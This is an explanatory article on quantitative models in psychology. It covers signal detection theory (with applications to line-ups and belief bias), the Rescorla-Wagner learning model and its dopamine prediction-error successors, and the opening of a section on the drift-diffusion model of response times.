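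In radiology, hospitals can use the method to compare machines separately from how readily their doctors call a scan abnormal. Swets and colleagues had 12 radiologists rate the brains of 136 patients for signs of disease. Six radiologists used CT scans, and six used an older method with radioactive tracers. The researchers knew which patients had disease from tissue samples in 84 cases and from eight months of follow-up in the other 52. The ratings gave an ROC for each kind of scan, and both ROCs were again close to straight lines on z axes.

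Eyewitness research adopted the theory late. Gronlund and Benjamin (2018) attribute part of the delay to applied research on witnesses being separate from basic research on recognition. The most important case was the police line-up. Witnesses see all the faces at once in a simultaneous line-up and one at a time in a sequential one. For years researchers compared the two with the diagnosticity ratio, the rate of correct identifications divided by the rate of false ones. In 2011, Steblay, Dysart and Wells combined 72 tests, with 13,143 participants in total, and found ratios of 7.72 for sequential line-ups and 5.78 for simultaneous ones. By 2013, about a third of American police departments were using sequential line-ups.

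But caution alone raises this ratio. For the two observers with a d′ of 1.97, it is about 10 for the cautious one (0.69/0.07) and 3 for the lenient one (0.93/0.31). Several large experiments, with 5,411 participants in all, therefore compared whole ROC curves. None found sequential line-ups more accurate, and all found some evidence that they were less so. Witnesses shown one face at a time were less willing to choose anyone. A police force that wants this caution could get it from a simultaneous line-up by disregarding hesitant identifications.

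### Belief bias: three decades of a doubtful effect

Told that all flowers have petals and that all roses have petals, many people accept that it follows that all roses are flowers. It doesn't, but the conclusion is true, and people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they believe. Psychologists call this belief bias. In a 1983 experiment that set the pattern for later work, Evans, Barston and Pollard varied both the validity of arguments and the believability of their conclusions. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, give the percentages of arguments that people accepted as valid:

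| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 92% | 46% |
| Invalid argument | 92% | 8% |

When the conclusion was believable, people accepted valid and invalid arguments equally often. When it was not, they accepted valid arguments more often, by 38 percentage points. Researchers inferred that people reason better about conclusions they don't believe, and for nearly 30 years they built theories to explain why. One theory was that people accept believable conclusions uncritically and examine only the others. Another was that people imagine a situation that fits the premises and look for counterexamples only if the conclusion seems false. Researchers considered a theory viable only if it could account for this interaction between belief and validity.

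Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010), in *Assessing the Belief Bias Effect with ROCs*, argued that the interaction came from the way researchers measured it. The standard analysis subtracts the rate at which people accept invalid arguments (false alarms, F) from the rate at which they accept valid ones (hits, H), then compares the differences. This assumes that H − F stays constant when only willingness changes, so the ROC must be a straight line with a slope of 1 on ordinary axes. Suppose the curve has the shape signal detection theory predicts, and people can tell valid from invalid arguments with a d′ of 1, whatever the conclusion. With a strict criterion for unbelievable conclusions, they might accept 68% of the valid arguments and 30% of the invalid ones, a difference of 38 points. With a looser criterion for believable conclusions, they would accept 94% and 70%, a difference of 24 points.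 Researchers using the standard analysis would then wrongly conclude that belief affected reasoning.

Dube and colleagues collected confidence ratings and found curved ROCs. Believability affected how readily people accepted arguments, but there was no sign that it affected how well they told valid arguments from invalid ones. If so, most of the existing theories explained an effect on this ability that does not exist.

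Replication could not have exposed the mistake, which makes it harder to notice than unreliable data. In the example, the 14-point gap between the two differences is real and will appear in every careful repetition. Larger samples make it more certain to be statistically significant, and a long run of successful replications makes the wrong interpretation look secure. The line-up studies, with their 72 tests, went wrong in the same way.

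The 1983 percentages fit the new account less neatly than the example does, though. The table gives a d′ of 0 for believable conclusions and about 1.3 for unbelievable ones, so that experiment's effect remains even with the new measure, and the argument depends on the later data.

Defenders of the older interpretation reanalysed Dube and colleagues' results along with older ones and argued that the ROC is straight when people simply answer "valid" or "invalid", as they did in most of the research. They attributed the curvature to the way people use confidence scales. They also argued that an earlier model by Klauer and colleagues, in which belief can affect reasoning itself, fits the old data well.

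A second objection was that believable conclusions might make every argument seem stronger, valid or not, rather than leading people to shift their criterion. This would move both distributions to the right. If the criterion stayed fixed, the hits and false alarms would be the same as if the criterion had moved to the left, so an ordinary ROC cannot separate the two explanations. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019), in *Belief bias is response bias*, used a more elaborate model to try to distinguish them, and favored a criterion shift.

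Trippas and colleagues then reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants. The team included Kellen and Dube, who had been on opposite sides. Earlier analyses had pooled everyone's responses, which can distort an ROC, so the team used a model that allows for differences between people, arguments and studies. Overall, as Dube and colleagues had said, believability did not affect how well people told valid from invalid arguments. But it did seem to do so for some people, depending on their reasoning ability. Similarly, Trippas and others had earlier found that belief affected accuracy among more able people when arguments were complex and time was unlimited, as *The neural correlates of belief bias* describes.

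They also found that the ROCs were not systematically asymmetric, so the equal-variance model was good enough. Researchers could therefore use it to reanalyse decades of plain "valid" or "invalid" answers without rerunning the experiments to collect confidence ratings. On the main question, the correction has held up better than the theories it challenged.

### A blind test of the experts

If psychologists can measure sensitivity separately from bias, they should be able to tell from unlabelled data which one an experimenter changed. Starns, Cataldo and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Theoretical Conclusions With Blinded Inference to Investigate a Potential Inference Crisis*, asked specialists in recognition memory to do this.

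They first ran an experiment with 459 people, who studied 50 words and then tried to pick them out from 50 new ones. To change sensitivity, they showed each word once, twice or three times. To change bias, they told people to avoid false alarms, to avoid misses, or to avoid both equally, and displayed "BAD ERROR!" after the wrong kind of mistake. They made the results into seven small data sets, each comparing two groups of about 25 people. In two sets the groups differed only in sensitivity, in two only in bias, in two in both, and in one in neither. The specialists did not know how many sets were of each kind. Of 121 researchers invited, 46 took part, in 27 teams whose leaders averaged nearly 15 years of experience since their doctorates. For each data set, the teams gave the probability of each of the four possibilities.

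Starns and colleagues scored teams only on the easier question, whether the memory manipulation differed. The teams were right 68% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. To find out how much of the error was bad luck, Starns and colleagues simulated similar data and analysed them with a method they knew to be valid. The method got at least five of the seven right in 90% of simulations, and six of the seven right on the actual data. Nearly half of the teams got fewer than five right. On a score that penalises misplaced confidence, about a third of the teams did worse than a team that answered "50%" every time.

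The averages for each group suggest why some data sets were harder than others. These are the values of d′ calculated from them for four of the seven:

| Data set | What the experimenters changed | d′ in group 1 | d′ in group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Bias only | 1.43 | 1.50 |
| F | Memory only | 1.45 | 2.49 |
| A | Bias only | 1.85 | 2.30 |
| B | Both | 1.73 | 1.87 |

In D and F, the theory works as it should, and most teams answered correctly. In A, sensitivity appears to change, although both groups saw every word three times. In B, it barely changes, although one group saw the words twice as often. With so few people in each group, chance differences in memory can easily be this large. The teams' answers for A were spread almost evenly from 0% to 100%.

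A careful analyst would have reported more doubt about A and B, so part of the failure lies in statistical judgment rather than the theory. No technique stood out as good or bad, and teams using the same measurement model reached different conclusions. Even H − F, a measure based on a rival theory, did well in the simulations, because the differences in bias were moderate. Fourteen teams tried again with confidence ratings, which should have helped, but the largest changes in their scores were for the worse. Starns and colleagues use "inference crisis" to describe a field whose data replicate but whose researchers often draw the wrong conclusions from them. They caution that their result covers only one kind of inference.

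### How well the theory has accumulated

Researchers still use the core equation. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* describes the theory as the primary model of performance in sensory experiments, and new uses keep appearing. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025) applies the 1954 definitions of sensitivity and bias to people who fail to report an unexpected object while attending to something else. Researchers also still derive testable predictions from the theory, such as the shape of the ROC in a reasoning task.

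Later models contain earlier ones. Signal detection theory kept Fechner's noise and added a criterion, and the unequal-variance model reduces to the original when s is 1. This extra parameter is easier to justify than some of those in psychophysics, because two points on an ROC are enough to fix the curve's slope and position, and every further point tests the model. In *Physiological Implications of Psychophysical Data* (1961), Tanner had recommended working this way, starting with simple models of a few observable variables and using data to eliminate or expand them.

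Manipulations of memory and of bias mostly change the parameters they should, as in data sets D and F, but recovering the right answer from a small sample is harder than the literature had assumed. Luce's complaint that d′ does not carry over directly to tasks with more stimuli still holds, although the theory does predict performance when people choose between a signal and a non-signal. Trippas and colleagues used an extension of that prediction to more than two options in an experiment that supported their conclusions about belief.

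The greatest strength of signal detection theory is that researchers can trace a failure to a particular assumption. When slopes differed from 1, they could drop the assumption of equal variances and keep the rest of the theory. When the interaction in belief bias came into question, they could point to the assumption about the ROC implicit in H − F. But an ROC cannot show that the underlying distributions are normal because, as Swets noted, stretching or compressing the evidence scale leaves the curve unchanged as long as the order stays the same. It also cannot show whether a criterion moved or both distributions did, which is why the dispute over belief bias needed further experiments and models after the ROCs had been collected.

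## The Rescorla-Wagner model: learning from prediction error

The Rescorla-Wagner model describes how animals and people change with experience, whereas signal detection theory describes how people decide at a given level of ability. The model is one short equation, so its successes and failures are unusually easy to trace.

### What pairing could not explain

In Pavlovian conditioning, an experimenter repeatedly presents a neutral cue, such as a tone, just before something that matters to an animal, such as food or an electric shock. The animal comes to react to the cue itself, for example by approaching the food tray or freezing. A practical reason for studying learning this way is that the experimenter controls every trial, whereas an animal that presses a lever for food determines when the next reward comes (Pearce and Bouton, 2001, *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals*).

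In the late 1960s, Leon Kamin showed that animals do not always learn to associate a cue with an outcome that occurs close to it, contrary to early theories. One group of rats first learned that a noise signalled a shock, and then received the noise and a light together, followed by the same shock. A control group received only the trials with both cues. All the rats experienced the light with the shock equally often, but when Kamin later presented the light alone, the control rats feared it and the others showed little fear. The first group's earlier learning about the noise had "blocked" learning about the light. Kamin suggested that animals learn about an outcome only when it surprises them.

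Other results supported the same conclusion. Robert Rescorla argued that learning depends on whether a cue changes the chance of an outcome, not on how often the two coincide. He then moved to Yale and worked with Allan Wagner on a model to explain all these findings. *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model* (Siegel and Allan, 1996) reports that Rescorla and Wagner presented the model at a conference in May 1969, with Kamin in attendance. They published it in 1972.

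### The equation

On each trial, the model changes the strength of every cue present by

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV).

V is the cue's associative strength, or how strongly it predicts the outcome, and ΔV is the change in V on that trial. The learning rates α and β lie between 0 and 1. α depends on how noticeable the cue is, and β depends on the outcome. λ is the maximum strength the outcome can support, and is zero when no outcome occurs. ΣV is the total strength of all the cues present, so the bracketed term, λ − ΣV, is the actual outcome minus the expected one. This difference is called the prediction error.

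The sum is the main innovation. In an earlier model by Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller, each cue's associative strength changed according to its own error, λ − V, regardless of which other cues were present.

Suppose αβ is 0.3 for every cue and λ is 100. Cue A gains 30 on its first pairing with shock, 21 on the second and 14.7 on the third, and reaches about 97 after ten trials. If the experimenter now adds cue B, the two cues share the remaining error of about 3, and B ends up gaining about 1.4. In a control group, where both cues start at zero, they share the full 100 and B reaches 50. Under Bush and Mosteller's rule, B would reach 97 after ten trials in both groups.

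The control group's 50 is also less than the 97 that B would reach alone. Psychologists call this overshadowing, and Pavlov had already described it.

The model also treats the animal's surroundings as a cue. If shocks are as common without the tone as with it, the surroundings gain strength and leave little for the tone to predict. The animal can therefore act as if it were comparing the probability of shock with and without the tone, even though it calculates neither.

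### Predictions that came out of the equation

Rescorla and Wagner designed their model to explain blocking, so blocking is weak evidence for it. Overexpectation is a better test. Suppose an experimenter trains A and B separately until each has a strength of 100, then presents them together with the same shock. The animal expects 200 and gets 100, so the error is −100. Each cue loses 30 on the first trial, 12 on the second and 4.8 on the third, falling toward 50. The model therefore predicts that more pairings with shock will make the animal less afraid of each cue, while a theory based on pairing predicts the opposite.

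Rescorla tested this in 1970 and found that animals did respond less to each cue afterwards. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* cites the result as evidence that unexpected reinforcement, rather than reinforcement itself, drives learning.

Strengths can also become negative. If shock follows A alone but not A and B together, A approaches 100 and B approaches −100, because their strengths must sum to zero when no shock follows. B is then a conditioned inhibitor, a signal that the shock will not come. The model predicts that B will reduce fear of other cues presented with it, and that animals will need more pairings of B with shock than usual to learn to fear it. Experiments have confirmed both predictions.

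The equation also implies that an animal should treat a cue as a sign of safety even though it has only ever met that cue together with a shock. If A and B both stand at 100, and an experimenter adds a new cue C and gives the usual shock, all three cues share the error of −100. A and B fall to about 67, and C falls from 0 to about −33, which makes it a safety signal. Kremer found this in rats in 1978, and Oxford University Press' *Chapter 4 Summary*, from a textbook on learning, includes such results among the discoveries that the model stimulated.

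Some of the model's successes depend on extra assumptions. In a 1968 experiment by Wagner and colleagues, cue X appeared on every trial with either A or B, and the outcome occurred on half of the trials. For some animals, the outcome always followed A and never B. For others, it followed each of them half the time. X was paired with the outcome equally often in both groups, but animals learned less about X when A was the better predictor. If the learning rate β is the same on all trials and the cues are equally noticeable, the equation gives X an average strength of 33 in both groups. Touretzky (2017) points out in *The Rescorla-Wagner Learning Model (and one of its descendants)* that the model reproduces the difference only if β is larger on trials with the outcome. If β is twice as large on those trials, X still reaches 33 in the group where A is the better predictor but averages 44 in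 the other.

### Failures and the assumptions behind them

Miller, Barnet and Grahame reviewed the model's record in *Assessment of the Rescorla-Wagner model* (1995) and related its failures to its assumptions. Several of the best-known failures involve extinction, in which an experimenter presents a trained cue without the outcome until the animal stops responding.

| Finding | What the equation implies | Assumption at fault |
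|---|---|---|
| Latent inhibition, or cue preexposure: animals are slow to learn about a cue they have already met without consequences | No error occurred, so the cue is as good as new | A cue's α never changes |
| Spontaneous recovery: an extinguished response returns after a delay | Time alone changes nothing | An animal retains only the current V of each cue |
| Animals usually relearn an extinguished response quickly | A cue back at zero learns like a new one | An animal retains only the current V of each cue |
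| A conditioned inhibitor remains inhibitory when presented alone | V rises from −100 to −70 on the first trial, and then toward zero | Inhibition is the exact opposite of excitation |
| Patterning: animals learn to respond to A and B together but to neither alone | If A and B are both at zero, so is the pair | The strengths of separate cues add up |

Spontaneous recovery is particularly damaging to the model. Miller argues in *Challenges Facing Contemporary Associative Approaches to Acquired Behavior* that any theory in which each trial overwrites a running total will fail to explain it, and he sees no simple fix. In an experiment from his laboratory, rats heard clicks followed by a tone and later learned that the tone signalled shock, which made them afraid of the clicks too. Some rats also heard the tone alone, before or after the trials with clicks. In tests within days, hearing the tone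 alone after those trials reduced fear of the clicks more than hearing it before them. After a few weeks, hearing it before them had the larger effect. The rats must have retained something from the earlier phase that a running total would have lost.

*Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* reports some progress by treating the surroundings as a cue. Suppose a tone has a strength of 100 when extinction begins in a neutral room. The tone and the room share the error, so the tone falls only to 50 while the room falls to −50. The two cancel out, so the animal stops responding, but it will respond again if someone plays the tone elsewhere, as experiments show. If inhibition also fades with time, the response will also return in the same room, which is called spontaneous recovery. Fading is an added assumption, but it leads to a new prediction that spontaneous recovery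 depends on the context.

The model's problem with patterning has a simpler fix. Modellers add a third, imaginary cue, present only when A and B appear together, and let that cue gain the associative strength. Touretzky calls this "a hack". It works, but it doesn't explain when animals treat two cues as a new whole, a question that later became central to the dispute over blocking.

The model also assumes that animals' behavior shows what they have learned. Miller and Louis Matzel proposed instead that a rat in a blocking experiment does learn about the added cue but does not respond to it while the original cue remains a better predictor. If so, extinguishing the original cue should make the rat respond to the added one. The Rescorla-Wagner model predicts no such change, because a cue's strength cannot change when the cue is absent. Blaisdell, Gunther and Miller reported this recovery in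 1999, but Peter Holland reported the same year that he had found none.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Nicholas Mackintosh changed the assumption that α is fixed. In his 1975 theory, animals pay more attention to a cue that predicts the outcome better than the other cues present, and less to one that does not. A cue that nothing follows predicts no better than its surroundings do, so it loses attention, and latent inhibition results. But Mackintosh also dropped the sum and returned to each cue's own error:

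ΔV = αβ(λ − V).

On this account, blocking happens because animals stop attending to the added cue. They have to experience the cue to learn that it is uninformative, so on its first trial it should gain as much associative strength as it would in a control group. With the earlier numbers, that gain is 30, whereas the Rescorla-Wagner model gives less than 1. Pearce and Bouton find evidence for both accounts and think that blocking probably has several causes.

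Pearce and Hall (1980) also let attention vary, but in nearly the opposite way. In their theory, animals attend most to cues whose consequences have recently surprised them, and pay less attention once they can predict what follows. This explains latent inhibition too, since nothing surprising follows the cue. Experiments have not settled which rule is right. For example, animals that have learned to choose by colour learn a new colour problem faster than a new problem about the angle of lines, as Mackintosh's theory predicts, but Pearce and Bouton describe the overall evidence as contradictory.

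Wagner later explained latent inhibition through memory. If a room reminds an animal of a cue, the cue no longer surprises the animal there, so the animal learns less about it. Experiments have confirmed that latent inhibition weakens in a different room. The theory also implies that time spent in the original room without the cue should weaken latent inhibition. One study supported this prediction and two did not.

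Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s, changes the treatment of time. The Rescorla-Wagner model updates once per trial, so it cannot describe what happens between a cue and its outcome. Temporal-difference learning updates at every moment, using the error

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now),

where r is the reward at that moment, V is the total reward predicted from then on, and γ, at most 1, discounts later rewards. If a trial has only one moment, V(next) is zero and the error is the same as Rescorla and Wagner's. The new term explains why animals also learn about a cue that signals another cue. If a light comes before a tone that already predicts food, the tone raises the prediction and the light gains strength, even without food. In the Rescorla-Wagner model, a light paired with such a tone and no food becomes an inhibitor.

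Dayan and Long point out that the successor to the Rescorla-Wagner model, like the original, adds up the predictions of separate cues, an assumption that some conditioning experiments contradict.

### Dopamine as a prediction error

In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that dopamine neurons in the midbrain signal the temporal-difference error, although nobody had designed the equation with these neurons in mind. Schultz had recorded from these cells in monkeys. At first, the cells fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. After the monkeys learned that a cue predicted the juice, the cells fired at the cue instead. If the juice then failed to arrive, their firing dropped when it was due. With a reward of 100 and γ = 1, the equation gives an error of 100 at the juice before learning. After learning, it gives 100 at the cue, zero at the juice, and −100 if the juice does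 not come.

Later researchers used blocking to test whether dopamine neurons signal prediction error. In 2001, Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz found that dopamine neurons in monkeys responded much less to a blocked cue than to a comparison cue. In 2013, Steinberg and colleagues activated dopamine neurons in rats when the reward arrived on trials with both cues, and the rats learned about the cue that would otherwise have been blocked. This is stronger evidence than the recordings because the experimenters supplied the missing error signal themselves.

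Jeong and colleagues challenged this account in 2022. They proposed that animals work backwards from a reward to what caused it, and that dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. In one of their tests, mice received sugar water at random times with no cue, and their dopamine response grew with experience. If dopamine signals prediction error, the response should have stayed level or shrunk as the mice came to expect sugar there.

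More recent evidence is divided. In 2025, Qian and colleagues gave mice extra rewards between trials. The mice's licking and their dopamine response to the cue both fell when the extra rewards came without warning, but not when another cue signaled them. Jeong's model did not predict this difference. Temporal-difference learning did, if it represented the time between trials suitably. But Burke and colleagues, from the same laboratory as Jeong, found that mice whose rewards came ten times further apart needed only about a tenth as many pairings to learn. If that holds generally, the learning rate depends on the time between rewards, whereas the Rescorla-Wagner model treats α and β as fixed properties of the cue and the outcome.

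Prediction error remains the standard account. The 2026 review *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* describes the Rescorla-Wagner model as by far the most influential early theory built on prediction error.

### How reliable is blocking?

Blocking became an effect that every theory of conditioning had to explain, and researchers reported it in species from snails to humans. Maes, Boddez and colleagues wanted a dependable procedure for studying its causes in rodents, but *The elusive nature of the blocking effect* (2016) reports fifteen experiments that failed to produce blocking.

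The fifteen experiments used mice and rats, in Leuven and Los Angeles, with either shock or food. One group learned about cue A and then received A and X together. The control group learned about a different cue, B, before the same trials with A and X. No experiment found a significant difference between the groups in responding to X. Combined, the results were about eight times as likely if there was no blocking as if there was. The last experiment was a preregistered replication of a published study, with 60 rats and a better than 90% chance of detecting an effect of the published size. However, the rats in both groups barely responded to X, so blocking would have been hard to detect.

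Under the Rescorla-Wagner model, such an experiment works only if A already predicts the outcome when X first appears and learning about B does not carry over to A. With carry-over, the control group would show blocking too. Where Maes and colleagues had records of the training, responding had levelled off before X appeared and the carry-over seemed incomplete. They also questioned some published successes. Kamin's control rats had received fewer shocks, so the rats in the blocking group may simply have become used to them. In designs like the monkey experiment, the comparison cue appears alongside a cue that the animal has learned does not predict the outcome. This may reduce overshadowing of the comparison cue and make the blocked cue look weak by contrast. Maes and colleagues accepted that blocking exists, but thought that journals' preference for positive results had made it look more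 reliable than it is.

Soto replied in *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking* that most of the failures were unsurprising. In ten of the experiments, A and X were both sounds. Several newer models assume that animals tend to treat two similar cues as a new whole, so less of what they know about A carries over to the pair. If only half of A's 97 carried over, the error when X first appeared would be about 51 instead of 3, and X could still gain plenty of strength. Of the other five, three had too little responding in the control group for blocking to be detected. The remaining two used mice. Soto suggested that these mice had needed more training with A, because *The effect of the amount of blocking cue training on blocking* (Sanderson, Jones and Austen, 2016) had found that a light blocked a sound in mice only after extended training.

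Soto's models existed before the failures but did not clearly predict them. Maes, Krypotos and colleagues reply in *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative* that the models eliminate blocking only if animals treat the two sounds as a new whole, and nothing in the models determines when they will. Other laboratories had obtained blocking with two sounds. Two of Soto's three models also predict weak responding to X in both groups, whereas most of the animals responded strongly. Soto acknowledged that, to his knowledge, nobody had directly tested whether similar cues reduce blocking.

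Maes and colleagues also calculated that, if each of the ten experiments had a 70% chance of detecting blocking, the chance of all ten missing it was below 0.01%. But they based that 70% on published effect sizes, which are too large if journals mostly publish successes. In that case, the ten failures are less surprising. The calculation therefore casts more doubt on the published record than on Soto's theory.

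Overshadowing, another form of competition between cues, is also inconsistent. Schmidt and De Houwer (2019) list conditions that weaken it, including longer training and a weaker relation between cue and outcome, and note that researchers often disagree about which conditions matter. Soto is right that the model's support doesn't come from blocking alone, since overexpectation and conditioned inhibition also support it. But the equation implies a difference as large as 1.4 against 50. If careful experimenters can fail to find blocking fifteen times, the equation leaves out something important about when cues compete.

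### Influence and correctness

Siegel and Allan conclude that few models in experimental psychology have been as influential as the Rescorla-Wagner model. They describe its use in research on word learning, judgments of cause and effect, reasoning by pigeons, and what makes strangers attractive. For example, Gluck and Bower asked people to diagnose imaginary patients with either a common or a rare disease. One symptom was equally good evidence for both, but people who saw it chose the rare disease more often. A simple network reproduced this bias using the "delta rule", an engineering method for correcting errors that is mathematically equivalent to Rescorla and Wagner's equation. Researchers have since fitted the same rule to the choices of language models.

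Eronen and Bringmann object that psychologists still use the model despite its failures. Its users have largely conceded those failures. Siegel and Allan quote a 1995 review by Miller, Barnet and Grahame, which found that every newer model either was highly complex or had a list of failures at least as long. That is a reason to keep the model as a first approximation, but the review also warned against regarding it as correct or judging other models by whether they match it. Pearce and Bouton counted over 330 citations in the early 1980s and over 480 in the late 1990s, but this rise doesn't show that psychologists should keep using the model, because papers that refute a model also cite it.

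The model's weakest point is measurement. It assumes only that a stronger association produces at least as strong a response, and doesn't specify how much stronger the response should be. Researchers can therefore test whether a cue with a strength of 50 gets more response than one with a strength of 1.4, but not whether those values are correct. They also often choose α and β to suit the experiment, whereas they calculate d′ directly from an observer's hits and false alarms. The model is therefore better at predicting the direction of a change, even a surprising one such as a cue losing strength when shock follows it, than its exact size.

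The Rescorla-Wagner model's central idea, that learning is driven by prediction error, has lasted better than its other assumptions. Pearce and Bouton found that most theories of conditioning still correct errors in a similar way, and Soto notes that most still use one error shared by all the cues present. Temporal-difference learning includes the original equation as a special case, and it predicted how dopamine neurons behave. Eronen and Bringmann's criticism applies to people who use the 1972 model as a complete account of conditioning, but it is less persuasive against those who kept its error term, replaced the assumptions that had failed, and derived predictions that others could test.

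## The drift-diffusion model: how decisions take time

For quick decisions between two options, the drift-diffusion model predicts both the answer and how long a person takes to give it. Neither signal detection theory nor the Rescorla-Wagner model predicts response times.

### Why speed and accuracy belong together

Suppose two people decide whether strings of letters are real words. One is right 95% of the time and takes 0.64 seconds on average. The other is right 88% of the time and takes 0.49 seconds. The faster person may be worse at the task, or just less careful. People can trade accuracy for speed, so neither number measures ability on its own, and any rule for combining them assumes something about how accuracy changes with speed.

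The drift-diffusion model assumes that people collect noisy evidence until they have enough for one response. The running total x starts somewhere between two boundaries, at 0 and a, and changes at each moment by

dx = v dt + s dW.

The first term is a steady push toward one boundary. The second is random noise, with a standard deviation of s√t over a time t. With v = 0.2 and s = 0.1, a tenth of a second adds 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.03, so the total often moves the wrong way for a while. The person responds when the total reaches a boundary, and makes an error if it is the wrong one.

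Researchers estimate four main parameters:

- Drift rate, v, is the average speed at which evidence accumulates. It is higher when the stimulus is clearer or the person is better at the task.
- Boundary separation, a, is the amount of evidence the person requires, and reflects caution.
- The starting point, z, is halfway between the boundaries for an unbiased person and closer to the favoured response for a biased one.
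- Non-decision time is the time it takes to perceive the stimulus and make the movement. The model adds it to the decision time.

The noise s only sets the units, because doubling s, v, a and z together leaves every prediction unchanged. Some researchers set s at 0.1 and others at 1, so the same person can have a drift rate of 0.2 in one paper and 2 in another.

When the starting point is halfway, the proportion of correct responses P and the mean decision time are

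P = 1/(1 + e^(−av/s²))

mean decision time = (a/2v)(2P − 1).

The two people in the example could have the same drift rate, 0.2, and the same non-decision time, 0.3 seconds, and differ only in boundary separation, which would be 0.15 for the slower person and 0.10 for the other. If the slower person's drift rate then fell to 0.15, their accuracy would drop to 90% and their average time would rise to 0.70 seconds. Weaker evidence and greater caution both slow responses, but only caution makes them more accurate.

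The spread of response times also helps distinguish a lower drift rate from wider boundaries. *The Diffusion Decision Model* (Ratcliff and McKoon, 2008) reports that a lower drift rate typically delays the slow end of the distribution about four times as much as the fast end, while wider boundaries delay it only about twice as much. The paper recommends the model only for single-step decisions that take less than about 1 to 1.5 seconds on average, which rules out most reasoning.

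### From Wald's test to Ratcliff's model

The idea comes from a statistical test that Abraham Wald published in 1945 for deciding between two hypotheses without fixing the number of observations in advance. If a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, an observer who keeps tossing until one side leads by four will identify the coin correctly 84% of the time, after about 13 tosses on average. Waiting for a lead of eight raises the accuracy to 96% but takes about 37 tosses on average. No other procedure achieves the same accuracy with fewer tosses on average. If each toss changes the lead by a very small amount and the tosses become very frequent, the lead follows the diffusion equation.

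Psychologists began applying such models to human response times around 1960. With a starting point halfway between the boundaries, the early versions predicted that errors take exactly as long as correct responses, which is almost never true. Errors are usually slower when people are careful or the task is hard, and faster when people are hurrying or the task is easy.

Roger Ratcliff explained the slow errors in 1978 by letting the drift rate vary from trial to trial, as it would if some words were easier to remember than others. Suppose a is 0.12 and the drift rate is 0.3 on half the trials and 0.1 on the other half. On the strong trials, people are right 97% of the time and take 0.19 seconds to decide. On the weak trials, they are right 77% of the time and take 0.32 seconds. Most errors come from the weak trials, so the average error takes 0.31 seconds and the average correct response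 0.25, even though errors and correct responses are equally fast within each kind of trial.

Donald Laming had already explained fast errors in 1968. If the starting point varies, some trials begin close to the wrong boundary, and on those trials an error is likely and quick. Ratcliff and others later combined the two kinds of variability. The combined model could even fit an experiment in which errors changed from slower than correct responses to faster.

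### A worked estimate

Fitting the full model requires the distribution of response times for errors as well as correct responses, and most people make few errors. In 2007, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, Han van der Maas and Raoul Grasman published a shortcut called EZ. It assumes an unbiased starting point and no variability between trials, which leaves three unknowns. A researcher can calculate them from the proportion correct P and the mean and variance of the correct response times. With L = ln[P/(1 − P)] and V for the variance,

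v = s × [L(LP² − LP + P − ½)/V]^¼

a = s²L/v.

For a person with P = 0.802, a mean of 0.723 seconds and a variance of 0.112, with s set at 0.1, L is 1.399 and the expression in square brackets is 0.997. Its fourth root is 0.999, so v is about 0.10, and a is 0.01 × 1.399/0.10, or 0.14. The mean decision time is (0.14/0.20) × 0.604 = 0.42 seconds. Subtracting this from 0.723 leaves a non-decision time of 0.30 seconds.

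The mean response time, which most psychologists analyse first, affects only the estimate of non-decision time. The estimates of the other two parameters depend on accuracy and the variance of response times. Wagenmakers's online calculator, *The EZ-Diffusion Model*, warns users who measured in milliseconds to divide the variance by a million, not a thousand.

### Do manipulations change only the right parameter?

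If the parameters stand for separate processes, harder stimuli should change only the drift rate, and instructions to be careful should change only the boundary separation. *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference* (Dutilh, Annis and colleagues, 2018) reports that tests of this selective influence have had mixed results. In a 2004 experiment by Voss, Rothermund and Voss, people judged the colour of squares made of green and orange pixels. The experimenters varied the difficulty, how careful people were, how often each colour was correct, and how easy the response was to make. Each manipulation changed the intended parameter, but more caution also lengthened the non-decision time. Arnold, Bröder and Bayen found a larger problem in recognition memory, where their manipulation of caution also changed the drift rate, though other experiments had cleaner results.

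Averages could hide some of these problems, because people may change their approach during an experiment. *Validation and Comparison of Non-Stationary Cognitive Models* (2024) tests four versions of the model whose parameters can change over time. In all four, the drift rate fell as the task became harder and boundaries were generally wider when the instructions emphasised accuracy, but the estimated widths differed between versions.

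The model may be measuring real changes in drift rate and non-decision time, in which case the mistake is the auxiliary assumption that instructions affect only caution. *Diffusion Decision Model* (Ratcliff, Smith and colleagues, 2016) accepts that extreme pressure to respond quickly can lower the drift rate. People who want to avoid errors may pay closer attention, which would raise the drift rate, or check that they have the right button before they press it, which would lengthen non-decision time. Dutilh and colleagues cite brain measurements that suggest instructions affect non-decision time.

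### Why older people respond more slowly

Older people are slower than younger people at almost every simple task, and psychologists have often taken this to mean that thinking slows with age. In the model, greater caution or slower perception and movement could also explain the difference. Theisen, Lerche and colleagues (2020), in *Age differences in diffusion model parameters*, combined 25 samples totaling 1,503 people to compare adults aged about 21 with adults aged about 70. The table gives the differences in standard deviation units, with positive numbers meaning higher values for the older group.

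| Parameter | Difference |
|---|---|
| Boundary separation | +0.73 |
| Non-decision time | +1.67 |
| Drift rate, perceptual tasks | −0.61 |
| Drift rate, memory tasks | −0.33 |
| Drift rate, deciding whether strings are words | +0.62 |

Older adults were more cautious, but the largest difference was in non-decision time. Their drift rate was lower in two kinds of task and higher in the third, perhaps because they have had more years to learn the words. Theisen and colleagues found signs of publication bias for all three parameters, so the exact sizes of the age differences are uncertain.

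Comparing only the young and the old leaves out the forty years in between. Von Krause, Radev and Voss (2022) included those years in *Mental speed is high until age 60*, which used data from 1,185,882 people aged 10 to 80 who had taken an online test of racial associations. They treated the test simply as a task of sorting words and pictures into two categories. Conventional methods would have been too slow for so many people, so they trained a neural network on simulated data to estimate each person's parameters.

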